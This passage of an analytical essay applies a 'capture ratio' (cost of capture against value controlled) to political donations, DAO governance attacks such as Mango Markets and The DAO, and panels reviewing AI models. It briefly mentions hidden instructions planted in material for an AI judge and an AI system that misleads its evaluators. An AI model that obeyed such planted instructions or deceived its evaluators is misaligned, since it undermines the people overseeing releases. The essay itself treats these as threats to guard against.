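"Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?" treats political giving as a form of consumption, like a donation to charity. About 21 million people gave an average of $115 in the 2000 elections, and few can have expected a personal return. Even top executives gave only about 0.05% of their pay.

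Other economists still treat contributions as an investment. In some models, a single donor faces many legislators who compete for the money, so the donor buys a lot for very little money, much as Dal Bó's briber does. Ansolabehere and colleagues object that such returns would attract other donors. In another model, legislators threaten to regulate an industry unless it contributes. They can collect large sums without changing policy much, and the amount they collect measures their power over the industry.

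The consumption account fits small donors well. It is less convincing for organised interests, which Ansolabehere and colleagues agree usually give like investors. The studies they surveyed also looked mainly at final votes, so they could miss favours such as a clause added in committee. Donors also tend to support legislators who already agree with them, which makes it hard to tell whether the money changed what those legislators did.

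A payment followed by a favourable decision doesn't reveal C, the cost of capture. If most of the legislators who took the sugar money would have voted for the subsidy anyway, the $192,000 paid for their goodwill, and changing enough opponents' votes might have cost far more. The weak effect of money in Congress is also poor evidence that an appointed AI reviewer would be hard to buy, because members of Congress have to satisfy the voters and party that elect them, and the reviewer has no voters to satisfy.

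The test is hard to refute because C covers every loss an attacker expects, including shame and the risk of prison. If nobody attacks a mechanism with a low ratio, a defender of the test can always say that some hidden loss made the true ratio higher. The ratio predicts something only if the person using it commits to figures for C and V before knowing the outcome.

### Capture at a high ratio

An attacker who wants to keep the votes has a lower C than one who plans to sell them. Suppose a controlling stake in a blockchain network costs $100 million, a hostile takeover would reduce its resale price to $60 million, and the takeover is worth $20 million to the attacker. A thief who intended to sell would lose $40 million on the stake, for a ratio of 2. A rival entrepreneur who valued the tokens at $95 million under new management would count a loss of only $5 million, for a ratio of 0.25. Justin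 Sun's purchase of Steem tokens may have been closer to the second case. An attacker with a political motive, such as a hostile government, may accept a loss at any ratio.

A fault in the code can make the price of votes irrelevant. In 2016, an attacker took about $50 million worth of Ethereum's currency from The DAO, the first large DAO, without having to win a vote, by using a loophole that allowed repeated withdrawals. At Keep3r Network, auditors found that members could vote more than once on the same proposal and have every vote counted. Someone with 1% of the tokens could have voted 51 times and counted as 51%, so an estimate of C based on buying a majority would have been about 50 times too high.

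Developers sometimes leave themselves a way around the vote, which makes C close to zero for them however expensive the votes are. *Demystifying the DAO Governance Process* (Ma, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) examined the programs of 16,427 DAOs and found more than 600 in which unidentified parties held special powers. In one, an administrator could change how long voting lasted and how many tokens a proposal required. The developer of VPANDA DAO used control over its token program to take more than a million locked tokens and exchange them for over $265,000, and the token lost 99% of its value.

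Ordinary security audits cover some of what the ratio misses. Feichtinger and colleagues found that auditors almost always report faults in code, while in most real incidents the weakness exploited was economic or human. An audit and a capture ratio therefore detect different problems, and a mechanism needs both. Neither would have helped Wonderland DAO, whose treasury manager was a convicted criminal who had hidden his identity.

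Ma and colleagues offer a different warning sign, a mismatch between a proposal's description and its code. They built software to compare the two, and report that their methods detected all 13 of the recent governance attacks they tried them on. But more than 60% of the proposals they examined lacked a consistent description, so a mismatch is weak evidence that any particular proposal is an attack.

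### What prosecution adds

Criminal law should raise the cost of capture (C), but the Mango Markets case shows how uncertain that increase can be. Mango Markets was a blockchain trading and lending service run by a DAO. In October 2022, Avraham Eisenberg traded with himself to drive up the price of its token, then borrowed about $110 million against his inflated position, emptying the treasury.

He then tried to use the DAO's vote to protect himself. According to Feichtinger and colleagues, he proposed to return most of the money if the DAO covered the service's bad debts and its members gave up legal action against him. The proposal failed, although members later passed a different one and recovered part of the funds. Even if his proposal had passed, it could not have bound the US government, which charged him. But a penalty that depends on a complaint from the captured body deters little,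 since the attacker can make the body withdraw the complaint.

Eisenberg had identified himself publicly and called the operation a legal trading strategy. A jury convicted him in 2024 of commodities fraud, market manipulation and wire fraud. Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader’s Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025) reports that on 23 May 2025 the judge acquitted him of wire fraud and vacated the other two convictions, leaving prosecutors to decide whether to retry him on those two charges.

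DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg* summarises why the judge acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud. Mango Markets had given its users no terms forbidding what he did, and the trial had produced no evidence that pressing "borrow" created a duty to repay. The software had also measured his collateral at its actual market value, so he had not misrepresented its value.

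Prosecutors appealed. In a filing of 22 December 2025, they argued that borrowing plainly implies repayment, and that the service's user guide told borrowers to pay interest and keep enough collateral until they repaid the loan. They also argued that fraud doesn't require a written contract, and that the lending program was no different in principle from the software banks use to approve loans.

The ruling did not make trades lawful just because code permits them. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) notes that the court judged Eisenberg's trades on other exchanges by their effect on the wider market, regardless of what Mango's software allowed. Juries can also convict quickly when they see a theft. According to Law360's *Cyber Consultant Convicted Of $53M Uranium Finance Heist*, a Manhattan jury took about two hours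 to convict a cybersecurity consultant of fraud and money laundering over the loss of more than $53 million from another cryptocurrency exchange.

Even a reliable court deters small captures much better than large ones. Suppose a convicted attacker would forfeit the whole gain and serve a prison sentence that they would pay $50 million to avoid. The attack breaks even when:

chance of conviction = gain / (gain + $50 million)

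| Gain | Chance of conviction needed to deter |
|---|---|
| $1 million | 2% |
| $110 million | 69% |
| $1 billion | 95% |

Eisenberg had identified himself, and prosecutors still couldn't be sure a conviction would stand. For an anonymous attacker with $110 million at stake, 69% looks far from achievable.

An oversight body can reduce the risk of capture at little expense by writing down what it forbids. If an AI panel's rules ban payments to reviewers, hidden instructions in submitted material and undisclosed interests, and applicants have to sign those rules, an offender can't easily claim that the procedure allowed the conduct. Written rules would add most against applicants who mislead an AI judge with carefully chosen wording, because that may not be illegal, while bribing a reviewer already is in many places.

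### Whether only the margin should count

One side accepts only the strict standard that Deb and colleagues set for blockchains, under which an attack must cost more than it yields. This standard is appealing because it doesn't require anyone to trust the participants. An honest majority may become dishonest as the potential gain grows, and the designers may not find out until the attack succeeds.

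The opposing view is that almost every working institution relies on something other than a high ratio to prevent capture. Classical agreement protocols rely on honest members, Bitcoin perhaps on altruism, and ordinary business on courts and long relationships. Anthropic's trust had a ratio of 0.02 in the earlier example, and nobody is known to have tried to buy it. Because nearly every committee fails the test, it can't help anyone decide which one to repair first.

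Both sides accept that reputation and law deter people, but they disagree about whether to count a deterrent that nobody can measure. Designers who leave it out underestimate C for every panel of named experts, while those who include it can make any mechanism pass by assuming a large enough penalty.

It is better to calculate C without the uncertain penalties and then work out how likely exposure would have to be for those penalties to close the gap. For the nine-member panel in the earlier example, it would have to be about 67% likely. People who know how investigations work can argue about whether that is realistic, which is easier than arguing about whether reviewers are honest. Where attackers are anonymous and can try again for free, the required likelihood will usually be unrealistic, and the strict standard is the right one.

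### Estimating V for AI decisions

The US General Accounting Office could estimate that the sugar programme cost consumers $1.1 billion a year because sugar has a price and the programme had run for years. A decision about a new AI model has no such history. The developer may know how much a three-month delay would cost it in sales, but has reason to keep the figure private. The harm from wrongly approving the model may depend on abilities that nobody has found yet.

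The test doesn't always require an exact estimate of the value controlled. Suppose the plausible gain from capturing a release decision runs from $20 million to $2 billion. A panel that costs $250,000 to capture fails anywhere in that range, and one that costs $3 billion passes. A better estimate of the gain would matter only for a panel that costs between $20 million and $2 billion to capture. Many small panels are probably so cheap to capture that they would fail under any plausible estimate.

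This shortcut works only for attackers whose gain has an upper limit. It can't show that a panel is safe from a government that wants a rival's model delayed, or from an AI system that has learned to mislead evaluators. Expected harm is even harder to bound, since one disaster missing from the estimate could outweigh everything in it.

### Whether publishing the ratio helps attackers

Publishing a DAO's ratio tells attackers little, because its treasury, delegated votes and rules are already public. Feichtinger and colleagues named Ampleforth in their paper and listed the DAOs in which nobody could cancel a proposal. A competent attacker could have collected the same data, though many ordinary members probably could not.

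Estimating C for a panel of people requires private information, which might include which reviewer is in debt, who hopes for a job at a developer, and how rarely anyone checks. Publishing these details would help people bribe the panel, and even announcing only that the panel had failed could attract bribe offers. The assessor could first give the details to whoever can fix the problem, then publish the method and a general result after a fixed period. Without a deadline, an organisation might withhold an embarrassing result indefinitely.

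Publishing the ratio also makes it harder to test as a prediction. Suppose a DAO reads that its ratio is 0.2, adds a veto, and is not attacked. The warning may have worked, but the case will be recorded as a low ratio with no capture. And once a good score brings customers or regulatory approval, designers will be tempted to raise the measured C. They could, for example, require large deposits that no procedure would ever confiscate.

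### A mechanism can pass and still be wrong

A high capture ratio is no evidence that a mechanism's decisions are right. If a fair coin locked in a vault decided which models to approve, it would pass the test because it is hard to capture, but it would approve about half of all dangerous models.

Token votes show the same gap in practice. Only about 34% of the proposals that Ma and colleagues checked described what their code would do, and fewer than 30% of those described it completely, so roughly nine in ten didn't fully explain to voters what they were approving. A higher price for those votes would not have made the voters better informed.

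Suppose two panels each review 100 unsafe AI systems. Nobody can bribe the first, but it mistakenly approves 20. The second mistakenly approves five, and outsiders buy approval for three more. The second panel approves fewer unsafe systems, eight compared with 20, even though its capture ratio is worse.

Counting approvals may still mislead, because attackers choose which decisions to buy. If each of the three purchased approvals did ten times the harm of an ordinary mistake, the second panel would cause 35 units of harm and the first 20. Choosing between the panels therefore requires each panel's error rate and capture ratio, and an estimate of how much more harm a purchased approval would do than an ordinary mistake.
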